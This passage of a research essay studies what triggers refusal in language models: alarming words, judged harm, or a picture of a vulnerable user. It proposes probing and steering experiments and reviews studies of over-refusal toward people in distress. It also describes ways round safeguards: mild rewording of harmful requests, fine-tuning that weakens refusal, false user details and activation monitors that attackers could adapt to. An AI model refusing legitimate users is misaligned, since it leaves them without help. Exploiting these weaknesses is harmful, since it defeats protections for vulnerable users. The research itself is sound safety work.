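Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training has made models sensitive to explicit identity words. Their dialect results support this, because implied identity produced hardly any extra refusal. But Gemma may have failed to infer the user's race, which the researchers did not check. Models can detect such implied identity, since Haq and Saldías cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models judged speakers of African American English more negatively even when race was not mentioned. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti saw a similar contrast between stated and implied gender in GPT-5.

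An older study found that a user's traits can also affect refusal when they are only implied. Li, Chen and Saphra reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user's biography described someone younger, female or Asian American. Even support for a particular American football team changed how often it refused. Team names are not alarming words, so the model had probably associated them with a kind of person. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models may not have the same associations.

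### The same words in a child's voice

Speech allows a stricter test because a researcher can change who seems to be asking without changing the words. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,902 harmful requests paired with first-person video, like those a wearer of smart glasses might send to an assistant. They took a tenth of these, generated each spoken request in five voices that differed in apparent age and sex, and sent the results to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that accepts speech and video.

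When the words stayed the same, the model showed no measurable extra caution towards children. It gave unsafe answers to between 68.3% and 72.1% of the requests, depending on the voice, and none of the differences between voices was statistically significant. It gave unsafe answers to girls' voices 0.2 percentage points more often than to women's, and to boys' voices 2.8 points less often than to men's. For requests that endangered the person asking, the rate of unsafe answers was 80.6% with both child voices, no lower than with the adult ones.

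This is a clear negative result, but for one small model. It fits the view that refusal depends on the request's content, whether its words or its harm, and doesn't support the view that this model protects young users. The model may still have encoded signs that the speaker was a child. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a safety test for spoken assistants, cites layer-by-layer analyses in which early layers encode cues from the voice and middle layers, which concentrate on the words, gradually suppress them. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) trained probes on such cues and found strong signals in some layers. A probe could therefore detect a child's voice in a model that responds to the child as it would to an adult.

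Training can apparently make models use these cues. *ParaBridge* (2026) describes an adapted speech model that recognised that a child was asking about a potentially dangerous activity and suggested supervised or age-appropriate alternatives. The unadapted model responded to the words alone and gave practical guidance. These are selected examples rather than rates, but they show the adapted model responding to the user's youth, which a transcript of the question would not have revealed.

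Han and colleagues found another reason models may fail to protect users. They asked nine models what each request was meant to achieve, whether it could cause harm, and whom it would affect. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the action and the harm in 84.4% of requests that endangered somebody visible in the video, but in only 46.8% of those that endangered the user. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the figures were 92.4% and 65.0%. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. If so, a model could form an accurate picture of a vulnerable user and still not refuse the request.

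### When refusal is the wrong response

A model that recognises that a user is vulnerable often has good reason not to refuse. *Beyond the Single Turn*, the study of refusals in mental health conversations, surveyed 32 users of chat models and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. When one user talked about how alcohol affected him more as he aged, the model said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He no longer felt that the model was on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared. A professional warned that a depressed person might take a refusal as proof that even the AI did not want to help.

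The professionals rated the refusals they reviewed somewhat more favorably than users did, with an average of 4.07 compared with 3.64 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). They generally supported referring people to human care because a model's replies in a crisis are hard to predict. One user who had been angry at a referral later thought that ChatGPT had been right to make it, although he lived ten minutes from a hospital. Other users found referrals useless or frightening, and one feared that calling a crisis line could bring police to the door. The samples are small, and most of the refusals in the survey's scenarios came from online complaints, so these ratings are weak evidence of how typical refusals affect people.

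Softer wording did not always help. Some users disliked replies that changed the subject while seeming to continue the conversation, and one preferred a blunt refusal because at least she could tell what had happened. Participants wanted the model to explain its limits without blaming them and to stay available to listen.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) lists four parts of a protective response to a distressed user: acknowledging the feeling, naming the risk, saying who is at fault, and telling the person what to do. A written reply can do all four without refusing the request. In one *ParaBridge* example, the adapted model was given the same question in a frightened voice and an excited one. It answered both, but reassured the frightened speaker and offered them a way to opt out.

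How researchers count such replies affects what they conclude. If a model detects a user's distress and gives a helpline number, it could appear to refuse more under Goel and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues counted only flat refusals, so by their measure the same model could appear not to have detected the distress at all.

Greater caution can also make support worse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, tested eight models, all now old, on 1,308 invented messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts. In one condition, the system prompt warned that the user had been expressing concerns about purpose and belonging, and told the model to respond carefully, without mentioning suicide itself. Harmful replies became rarer in seven of the eight models, falling from 20.3% to 10.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. But replies that met the researchers'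 standard for suitable support also became rarer in six models, falling from 60.8% to 34.3% in DeepSeek-R1.

The warning contained no obvious alarming word, so the change is some evidence that models respond to a description of the user. But the instruction to be careful could also have caused the change. A suitable reply had to avoid deepening the person's distress, offer more than general reassurance, and encourage them to seek support from other people, so a harmless reply could still be unsuitable.

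Clinicians ask questions to decide how to respond, which a model can't do if it refuses at the first mention of suicide. One professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* described asking a suicidal person whether they have a plan, have the means to carry it out, and have attempted suicide in that way before. Each "yes" raises concern and may call for a stronger intervention.

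## How to test for a representation of vulnerability behind refusal

No published experiment seems to vary alarming wording, harm and the user's vulnerability together and then trace the effect inside the model. Goel and colleagues came closest. They computed refusal directions for Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide. They then removed each direction while the model replied to posts by people with suicidal thoughts. On posts from a Reddit support forum, Llama's refusal rate fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, compared with 30.9% when they removed a random direction. So the direction a model uses to refuse harmful requests can also lead it to turn away a person in distress. But the posts contained words about suicide and also came from vulnerable people, so we can't tell from the result which of the two moved the activations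 along that direction.

An experiment built on the fasting question could separate them. It would change three things independently:

- **Wording.** Researchers add an unrelated word to the end of the question, either an alarming one or a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" or "garden".
- **Harm.** "How long can a person safely go without eating?" becomes "How long can I safely keep a person from eating?" The words are nearly the same, but the second question is about starving somebody else.
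- **Vulnerability.** In two earlier messages, the user mentions feeling guilty after meals and anxious about eating with other people. In the matched version, the user feels sleepy after meals and enjoys eating with other people.

The matched messages are necessary because even a bland biography can make refusal more likely, as Yildirim found. Researchers should also write the assistant's side of the earlier conversation in advance and keep it the same throughout. When Wang and colleagues simulated conversations in their work on eating disorders, the simulated users drifted from the original question.

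Crossing the three factors gives eight versions. The table shows what each view predicts if its trigger is the only one.

| Added word | Request | User | Alarming words | Harm of the request | Picture of a vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | harmless | not vulnerable | low | low | low |
| alarming | harmless | not vulnerable | high | low | low |
| neutral | harmful | not vulnerable | low | high | low |
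| neutral | harmless | vulnerable | low | low | changed |
| alarming | harmful | not vulnerable | high | high | low |
| alarming | harmless | vulnerable | high | low | changed |
| neutral | harmful | vulnerable | low | high | changed |
| alarming | harmful | vulnerable | high | high | changed |

Refusals in real models will have a mix of causes, so the size of each difference matters more than whether the results match a whole column. The lower four rows show whether the causes combine. For example, an alarming word might have little effect by itself but a large effect when the user already seems unwell.

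The last column reads "changed" because recognising vulnerability can also lower refusal. When Goel and colleagues gave Llama labels describing the themes of each Reddit post, such as loneliness or lethal suicidality, its refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, even though the labels added alarming words and made the user's condition more explicit. Its replies also became riskier by the study's own measure.

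### Choosing questions that can show an effect

In Yildirim's study, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 94.3% of the harmful tasks with no biography and 95.5% with the biography and disclosure. Refusal had little room to rise, so the small increase is weak evidence of how the model treats mental illness. Similarly, a question that the model never refuses can't be used to detect anything that lowers refusal.

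To limit the ceiling effect, Zhang and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that their main model refused at most 80% of the time. They also generated new replies to the unaltered prompts alongside the altered ones. This matters because a prompt chosen for its moderate refusal rate in one batch of replies may have quite a different rate in the next, even if its wording hasn't changed.

The plain fasting question will probably draw few outright refusals, so researchers could count a reply as a partial refusal if it leaves out the length of time the user asked for. They would also need many such questions, perhaps 60, with ten replies to each version. Replies to the same question tend to be similar, so adding questions improves the estimate more than adding replies.

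The harmful and harmless versions should come from the same writer and have the same form. The two-by-two experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* took its groups from different collections, so part of its result could have other explanations. Matching prompts by topic is not enough. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) paired 588 harmful spoken prompts with harmless ones on the same subjects, but the harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones were natural commands, so a direction computed from those pairs could partly reflect that difference. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that the grammatical form of a sentence affects refusal, so a question should stay a question in all eight versions.

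Requests at intermediate levels of harm would help, including some near the point where the model switches from answering to refusing. Reblitz-Richardson wrote five increasingly harmful requests about money, from setting a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of a crime, and kept their form as constant as possible. The most harmful request still contains "launder" and "illegal", so the wording becomes more alarming as harm increases. This experiment would need requests that become more harmful without using such words.

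### The same words about a different person

Naming the disorder adds an alarming phrase as well as information about the user. Researchers can keep the phrase and change whom it describes, by putting one of these sentences before the plain question:

- "I have an eating disorder."
- "My sister has an eating disorder."
- "The main character in my essay has an eating disorder."
- "I had an eating disorder as a teenager."
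- "I have never had an eating disorder."

Mentioning a sister or an essay could affect refusal by itself, so each sentence needs a twin about a harmless condition such as hay fever. Writing R for the refusal rate, the effect of the disorder belonging to the user rather than the sister is:

effect = [R(I, eating disorder) − R(I, hay fever)] − [R(sister, eating disorder) − R(sister, hay fever)]

The vocabulary view predicts an effect near zero, because "eating disorder" appears in both halves. The harm view predicts the same if harm doesn't depend on who asked. Only a model that uses the user's own condition should show a clear difference, in either direction.

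Pairs such as "Unlike my sister, I have an eating disorder" and "Unlike me, my sister has an eating disorder" make it harder to defend the vocabulary view by saying that the model has learned to react to "I have" next to the name of a disorder, since both people appear in both sentences. The sister is an imperfect control, because the user may be asking on her behalf and a careful model might hold back to protect her. The character in the essay is a cleaner comparison because the character can't be hurt.

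The past and denied versions are harder to interpret. One model tested in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) acknowledged risk in its first reply 85% of the time when a user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but 27% of the time when a user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The study measured acknowledgement rather than refusal, but the gap suggests that models respond differently to different kinds of past problems. A past eating disorder can also leave a person at risk.

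*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models are sensitive to negation, so a model should be able to tell "I have never had" from "I have". If it refuses both equally often, it may be matching words, or it may be discounting the denial. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a clinical finding that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. This doesn't imply that most people who deny such thoughts are at risk, but it suggests that discounting a denial can be reasonable. The decision should therefore rest on the comparisons with the sister and the character.

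### Hints and translations

The guilt and anxiety in the vulnerable version might themselves be weak cues, so a second set of hints could describe symptoms in everyday language. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) built short disclosures this way from questionnaires on depression and social anxiety. One describes someone who gets little enjoyment from their usual activities, sleeps badly and feels drained, without mentioning depression. Researchers could do the same with a screening questionnaire for eating disorders.

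Researchers should then check that human readers can tell which users are probably ill, since otherwise the model has nothing to detect. They should also check that the words in the hints, when appended to unrelated prompts, don't raise refusal more than the words in the matched messages do. Zhang and colleagues' method can be used for this second check, but it has to be repeated for each model because the rankings it produced differed between models.

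Translating the whole experiment, for example into Hindi, tests whether the effect depends on English spelling. It can't rule out a shallow reaction to the idea of an eating disorder, because that would survive translation. Translation also introduces failures that resemble refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and in another 51.5% the model had declined because of the language or had failed to produce a usable answer. In larger models, most of the answers labelled non-harmful were genuine refusals, so the translated test is more reliable for those models. Asking the model in a separate chat to summarise the request in English would show whether it had understood.

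### Judging the replies

Labeling each reply only as a refusal or not would miss much of what the experiment is meant to detect. Goel and colleagues had a judge model sort replies into explicit refusals, deferrals, generic replies that did not engage, replies that engaged, and non-responses. A helpline number counted as a deferral only if it replaced a real answer. With these categories, researchers could see a model become more careful without refusing more often.

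The judge that labels refusals should be given only the final question and the reply, because information that the user is ill might change how it labels the same cautious sentence. Rating whether the advice was safe does require information about the user, as Kempermann and colleagues showed, so that measurement needs a separate judge.

Informed judges can also make mistakes. In an example from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Gemma-4-31B assessed a reply to a distressed user who wanted advice on multi-day fasts. It identified signs of a possible eating disorder, including the user's misery at looking in the mirror, but still concluded that the reply broke none of 57 rules, citing the reply's medical disclaimer as one reason.

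Wang and colleagues scored their judge's agreement with a clinician on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was 0.77 overall, but 0.62 for helping users hide symptoms and 0.54 for stereotyped views of eating disorders, where the problem often lay in what the question implied. A judge is least reliable on the implicit cases that matter most here, so people should check a sample of replies from every version.

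### Tracing the effect inside the model

If the hints change refusal, the next step is to find what inside the model produces the change. Researchers would begin by training a linear probe on some hints, such as remarks about meals and company, and testing it on others, such as remarks about mirrors and clothes. The probe should also give a low reading when the sister is ill rather than the user. Researchers should take the activations at the end of the user's message, without adding a question about the user's health.

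The next step is to compare the probe's score with the wording floor, which is the score of a text classifier trained and tested on the same conversations. In an invented example, the classifier is right 62% of the time, the probe 83% and human readers 90%. Garg's formula gives (0.83 − 0.62) / (0.90 − 0.62) = 0.75, so the probe closes three quarters of the gap between the classifier and human readers. If human readers overlook some clues, the true ceiling is higher than 90% and 0.75 is too high.

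Researchers can test whether the model uses this information by steering its activations. They subtract the average activation for the matched users from the average for the vulnerable users to get a vulnerability direction, v. The conversations used to compute v should end in a question the model always answers, such as one about train times, so that v does not pick up a difference in refusal. Researchers then add v to the model's activations on the plain fasting question and subtract it from those on the question that follows the hints, without changing the text of either prompt.

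The direction may still overlap with harm or refusal. Let h be the harm direction and r the refusal direction, both of length 1. Researchers first take the part of r that is at right angles to h, and then remove both from v:

r′ = r − (r · h) h, rescaled to length 1

v′ = v − (v · h) h − (v · r′) r′

Suppose, in a made-up three-dimensional case, that h = (1, 0, 0), r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (2, 1, 2). Then r′ is (0, 1, 0) and v′ is (0, 0, 2), which keeps two thirds of v's length. If we skipped the first step and subtracted v's overlaps with h and r separately, we would get (−1.2, −0.6, 2). That vector has a negative component along the harm direction, so steering with it would make the request seem less harmful.

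If v′ no longer affects refusal, v may have worked only because it contained a harm or refusal component. If v′ still does, later layers might be using the user's condition to raise their estimate of harm. Researchers can check this by holding the harm component of those layers at its original value while they steer with v′. If the effect disappears, vulnerability acts through the judgement of harm. The model would still be using a picture of its user, but the harm view would be right that a judgement of harm is the last step before refusal.

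A model might also refuse because it suspects the user is hostile. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, editing one belief about the user often changed others, so researchers should also remove any overlap between the representations of vulnerability and inferred intent.

### Steering that only disrupts the model

Steering a model's activations in almost any direction can change its behavior. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B chose to carry out a harmful request rather than decline it 9% of the time without steering, 34% with a fear vector, and 41% with a random vector. Without the random vector for comparison, the increase under the fear vector would have looked like an effect of fear.

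A direction's effect should be compared with that of more than one random direction, because random directions vary widely in their effects. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested whether adding a harm direction would restore refusals in a small model after an attack had suppressed them. The harm direction restored 48% of refusals. Random directions of the same length restored 14% on average, but individual ones restored anywhere from 0% to 60%. In another test in the paper, replacing the whole activation with the average for harmful prompts restored every refusal, but so did using the average for harmless prompts, because the replacement itself interrupted the model's computation.

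Vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model by different amounts, so Zhang and colleagues added a second control. They lengthened their random vectors until these changed the model's predictions on benign prompts as much as the real direction did. The random vectors had to be 1.7 to 4.7 times their original length, and the real direction still had a larger effect on refusal in every model. The vulnerability direction should pass the same test. It should also affect refusal more than a direction built the same way for an unrelated trait, such as having hay fever.

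### How much of the effect passes through the representation

Steering shows that a representation can affect refusal, but not how much of the ordinary effect passes through it. For that, researchers take the plain question, (a), and set its component along v′ to the value it has after the hints, in version (d). The share is:

share = [R(a, component from d) − R(a)] / [R(d) − R(a)]

Researchers should also run the test in reverse, leaving the hints in the text and setting the component back to its value in (a). The two tests can give very different results, as Goel and colleagues' experiment illustrates, although it concerned the refusal direction rather than a picture of the user. A protocol written with clinicians, together with the labels describing each post, cut Phi-4-mini's refusals of the Reddit posts from 35.3% to 1.7% and moved the activations back along the refusal direction.

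When the researchers imposed that movement without the protocol, refusals fell to 15.2%, a drop equal to 60% of the full effect. When they kept the protocol but cancelled the movement, refusals rose only to 10.5%, a rise equal to 26% of the full effect. On a set of self-harm posts, both shares exceed 100%, which can happen when other routes push in the opposite direction. Random shifts did not reproduce the pattern in Phi-4-mini. In Llama, random shifts lowered refusal about as much as the real shift did, and cancelling the movement had no effect, so no share can be estimated. Researchers should report the results of both imposing and cancelling the movement, and estimate a share only when random shifts do not produce the effect.

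### Four invented results

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each is a change in refusal rate in percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points. The last two rows show the effect of changing the model's activations for the plain question without changing its text.

| Change | Favours alarming words | Favours harm | Favours a picture of a vulnerable user | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
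| alarming word instead of neutral word | +28 | +3 | +2 | +12 |
| harmful request instead of harmless one | +7 | +65 | +25 | +60 |
| hints of a disorder instead of matched remarks | +2 | +1 | +26 | +6 |
| user has an eating disorder instead of hay fever | +25 | +3 | +33 | +24 |
| sister has an eating disorder instead of hay fever | +24 | +3 | +7 | +18 |
| vulnerability direction added, overlaps removed | +1 | 0 | +18 | +19 |
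| random vectors of equal size added (average) | 0 | +1 | +2 | +17 |

Researchers should write down in advance what results would support each view. They could count the results as support for alarming words if an irrelevant word raises refusal, the name of the disorder raises it equally whoever is ill, and hints have no effect. The first column of results meets all three conditions. If researchers had tested only the user's disclosure, they would have found a 25-point rise in refusal and might have attributed it to protectiveness.

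The second column supports harm as the explanation, because refusal rises sharply with the harmful request and hardly at all with anything else. To confirm this, researchers would have to steer along the harm direction and show a larger effect on refusal than the same random controls produce.

The vulnerable-user explanation needs more evidence than the other two. Hints must change refusal, the disorder must matter more when it is the user's own, and steering along the direction must raise refusal more than the random vectors and the unrelated trait do, once the overlaps are removed. In the third column, the difference between user and sister is 33 − 7 = 26 points, and steering raises refusal by 16 points more than the random vectors do. Suppose copying the representation into the plain question raises refusal by 15 points, and resetting it after the hints lowers refusal by 12. Since the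 hints raised refusal by 26 points, between 46% and 58% of their effect passes through the representation. The harmful request still adds 25 points, so this model also responds to harm.

The last column doesn't show whether the model represents vulnerability. The rise of 6 points after the hints is one and a half standard errors. The user's own disorder raises refusal by 6 points more than the sister's, but that comparison has a standard error of nearly 6, because it combines two changes that each have a standard error of 4. Steering raises refusal by 19 points, but random vectors raise it by 17. The model responds to harm, and probably to alarming words. Reporting only the 24 points for disclosure and the 19 for steering could make these results look like strong evidence of a user model.

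### What input changes can establish for closed models

Outside researchers can't read or steer the activations of a closed model, but they can run every part of the experiment that changes only the text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to do this. An investigator model looks through a target model's replies for unexpected behaviour, makes 5 to 15 separate edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. A separate judge then checks whether the results support the proposed explanation for the behaviour.

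In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it. Karvonen and colleagues used open-weight models, but the edits require only sending prompts and collecting replies. An investigation cost about $1 to $2.

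For their test questions, they counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted with trivial rephrasing. These rules are sensible for finding large causes but too coarse for vulnerability, where the largest extra effect of disclosure Yildirim found on benign tasks was 8 points. With 30 replies per version and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error of a difference is about 13 points. Detecting a 10-point change reliably would take roughly 400 replies per version.

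With enough replies, comparing the user with the sister could show that a closed model's refusals depend on who is ill, and the hints could show that its behaviour can change without a stated diagnosis. Neither result would show whether the model refuses because the person is vulnerable or because it now represents the answer as more harmful. Karvonen and colleagues likewise define an explanation as a claim about a model's behaviour, not its internal computation. Researchers would also have to check the provider's stop reasons and error codes to rule out refusals by a separate classifier.

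Researchers need to send the edited prompt rather than ask the model whether it would have answered a different user. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data about that behaviour. The experiment gave no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own replies.

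Reading activations without changing them does not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, and asked it which edits would change a target model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. If a feature labelled "user with an eating disorder" were active just before a refusal, researchers would still have to change it to find out whether it contributed to the refusal.

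## What each answer means for robustness

The trigger a model relies on determines who suffers when refusal goes wrong and which fixes are worth trying. A model that relies on a mix of triggers can show all of the failures below.

### If alarming words trigger refusal

A model that reacts to alarming words refuses people who have good reason to use them, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, and answers harmful requests phrased in mild language. People who mean harm have the most reason to choose their words carefully, so these errors favour them over legitimate users.

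Safety tests can hide this weakness. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) concluded that widely used safety datasets rely so heavily on overtly alarming language that they overstate how safe models are. A benchmark would be more informative if it reported refusal separately for harmful prompts with and without such language, as Kwon's experiment did.

The obvious remedy is to keep models from learning to associate refusal with particular words during training. Xue and colleagues did this by adding harmless examples built from the learned triggers. Kim and Kim kept the training requests the same but changed the form of the replies to harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered test questions after training on each form of reply.

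| Reply to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| fixed thank-you, then explanation | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| refusal in 15 different wordings, then explanation | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
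| explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The thank-you did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it contains no refusal. A fixed opening is probably easy for the model to learn, and alarming words are enough to predict when to produce it. Kim and Kim also checked which part of each of 79 safe questions most affected the model's first word. It was a risky word in 48 of the questions after training with stock refusals, and in none after training on explanations alone.

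The improvement slightly reduced safety. In Mistral 7B, explanations that named the action raised the share of safe XSTest questions answered from 49% to 83%, but the share of harmful requests answered also rose, from 1% to 6% on AdvBench and from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. On four harder sets of adversarial prompts, explanation-only training was about as safe as the standard form in both models.

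Kim and Kim's remedy is based on the assumption that alarming words cause much over-refusal. It would probably help even if that assumption were wrong, because the model also learns to judge harm from explanations that name the action and its danger. It would do little for a person with an eating disorder who asks about fasting, because the explanations concern the request, not the person.

### If judged harm triggers refusal

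Rewording a harmful request is less likely to get it past a model that detects harm, but detecting harm doesn't guarantee refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept instructions that the models still represented as harmful.

Even harmless training can weaken refusal, so a company that adapts a model for its own use could lose much of the model's protection. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained three models to prefer safe replies and then fine-tuned them on everyday instructions. One standard attack succeeded 2.7% of the time before the fine-tuning and 43.6% of the time afterwards.

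A model that judges only the request also misses danger outside it. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) gives the example of a child who wants help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The homework request is harmless, and refusing it would not help her.

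Egal and Taskin examined the published categories of 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 categories with clear enough definitions, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. None covered a child reporting that somebody else was hurting them.

They then sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The chatbots did better when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm and refused, perhaps because this looks more like a harmful request. The sample is small, and the two researchers initially disagreed on the score for each of those six replies.

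### Training classifiers on intent

One way to improve a classifier's judgement of harm is to make it work out what the user wants before it labels the request. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people describe the user's goal in one sentence and assign a harm label for each of 1,275 difficult prompts. They chose prompts that an earlier classifier had given a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful.

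Their best classifier was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels and goals that matched the human description. Its F1 score for detecting harmful prompts averaged 0.836 over five test sets, compared with 0.818 when the reward ignored whether the goal was accurate. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 0.815. Rewarding accurate goals raised the score on XSTest from 0.904 to 0.958, though scores fell slightly on two of the other sets. Both versions had to write out a goal, so the gain came from making that goal more accurate.

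Intent training assumes that harm depends on what the user is trying to do, so it combines the harm view with the part of the user model that concerns intent. It also helps when words mislead a classifier, but a classifier that states the user's goal can still mislabel the prompt. Ferrao and colleagues looked at 71 harmless prompts that a simpler classifier had wrongly flagged and their best one had labelled correctly. For six of them, both classifiers had described the goal in largely the same words. In those cases, the simpler classifier had apparently identified the goal correctly but still based its label on alarming words.

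About 30% of the simpler classifier's errors persisted under all three improved training methods that Ferrao and colleagues compared. Some of these misclassified prompts may have no clear answer, since the human annotators agreed only moderately about harm (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

These classifiers read one prompt at a time, so the results apply more directly to a provider's filter than to the chat model's own refusals. The classifiers also offer little protection to vulnerable users. If somebody with anorexia asks about fasting, a classifier could correctly identify their aim and still label the request safe.

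### Monitors that read activations

If a model can recognise harm and still answer, a separate monitor could stop the reply. Guan and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B to detect harmful replies, and compared the probes with monitors that read the conversation's text. On complete replies, the best probe had an AUC of 0.982 and the best text monitor 0.996.

The probes needed much less additional computation because they reused activations that the chat model had already computed. The text monitor Qwen3Guard needed roughly 760,000 times as much as the probe that worked best while a reply was still in progress. That probe caught 91.3% of harmful replies and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8%, with false alarms on 5.8%, and usually raised its alarm earlier in the reply.

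Guan and colleagues next tested whether a probe could restore the safety that a 14-billion-parameter model had lost through everyday fine-tuning. They replaced each reply the probe flagged with a refusal. The average success rate of two attacks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still recognised the harm. The probe read activations from the separate 32-billion-parameter model as it reprocessed the finished conversations. That extra pass also removed the probe's compute savings. Blocking triggered by text monitors also reduced successful attacks, so reading activations was not essential. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the monitor.

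This kind of monitor relies on activations revealing harm even when the chat model doesn't act on it. It could still help if alarming words triggered the chat model's refusals, because it examines the reply as well as the request, and a harmful reply can reveal what a request without alarming words did not. However, the probe may itself have learned to detect wording, as Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes for malicious prompts did.

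Ordinary information about fasting would probably pass such a monitor, because it is dangerous only to certain readers. A monitor would also have to track the user's condition to catch it.

### If a picture of the user triggers refusal

A model that forms a picture of its user could protect people who never mention their condition, including those who don't think of themselves as ill. But this protection would depend on how accurate the picture is, and users can mislead the model.

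Zhong and colleagues found that the choice of email address affected how Claude treated a user. When borderline requests came with an address that one AI researcher had published, Claude was suspicious of them 11 percentage points less often than of ordinary users' requests. When the experimenters made up an address for her, the difference was 3.3 points. Suspicion is not refusal, so this is weak evidence of a gap in safety, but it shows how much an unverified detail can matter.

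Models may also trust users who reveal little about themselves, since the default user in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* was well-intentioned. The paper treats the effect of editing the user intent a model infers as a vulnerability and argues that safety mechanisms should withstand changes to the model's picture of its user.

False descriptions can also hurt the people who give them. A teenager who claims to be 25, or someone with an eating disorder who reports a healthy weight, may receive advice meant for somebody else. In Wang, Chu and colleagues' study, thin users received safer replies, which suggests that stereotypes can mislead the model even when users are honest.

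Age is also hard to infer reliably. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and Casal, 2026) tested three models on recordings of children under 13. The models placed the speaker above 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that gave ages put some children aged 5 to 11 above 18.

Some of the errors began outside the models. A software library encoded the recordings twice without warning, and one model then judged children aged 5 to 10 to be in their thirties and forties and made up explanations for its answers. Stewart and colleagues therefore argue for testing the whole system that delivers the audio, not only the model. A product that relied on these age estimates could stop protecting children without anybody noticing.

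Users can't easily correct an inference they never see. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) presents a system that infers from conversation whether a user is a minor, and warns of privacy risks and misuse. It recommends that the system's output never be the sole basis for a high-stakes automated action, and that people in uncertain cases be able to get human review and appeal.

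A model that recognises a vulnerable user also has to decide what to do next. Egal and Taskin point out that the classifiers they audited flag messages to block, filter or refuse them, which would make matters worse for a child reporting abuse. Notifying a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. A very sensitive detector would also raise many false alarms, since children often say things like "my dad yelled at me" when nothing is seriously wrong.

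### How quickly models revise their picture of a user

A user's situation can change during a conversation, or later messages may show that the model's first estimate of the user was wrong. In a small test on Llama 3.2 3B, a second user from a different age group took over partway through a chat. A probe for age detected the change almost immediately if the users announced it, and within two turns on average if they didn't. The new user often also changed the subject, for example from a teddy bear to an office memo, so the probe may have been detecting the topic rather than the user's age.

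Old information can still influence a model after the user updates it. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in conversations about bookings and similar tasks. They built pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user kept an earlier choice in one conversation and replaced it in the other. They then blocked the model's access to the user's first statement of that choice.

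When the user's earlier choice still applied, blocking the only mention of it cut the model's preference for that choice over the alternative by 14.66 on a logarithmic scale. After the user replaced the choice, the cut was 6.31, so the update had weakened the old statement's influence without removing it. Because hiding the only mention should cause some drop in both cases, the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

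Dokme and Heck also found that, just after an update, all eight models depended more on the new statement than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old statement, and the other four showed no clear difference.

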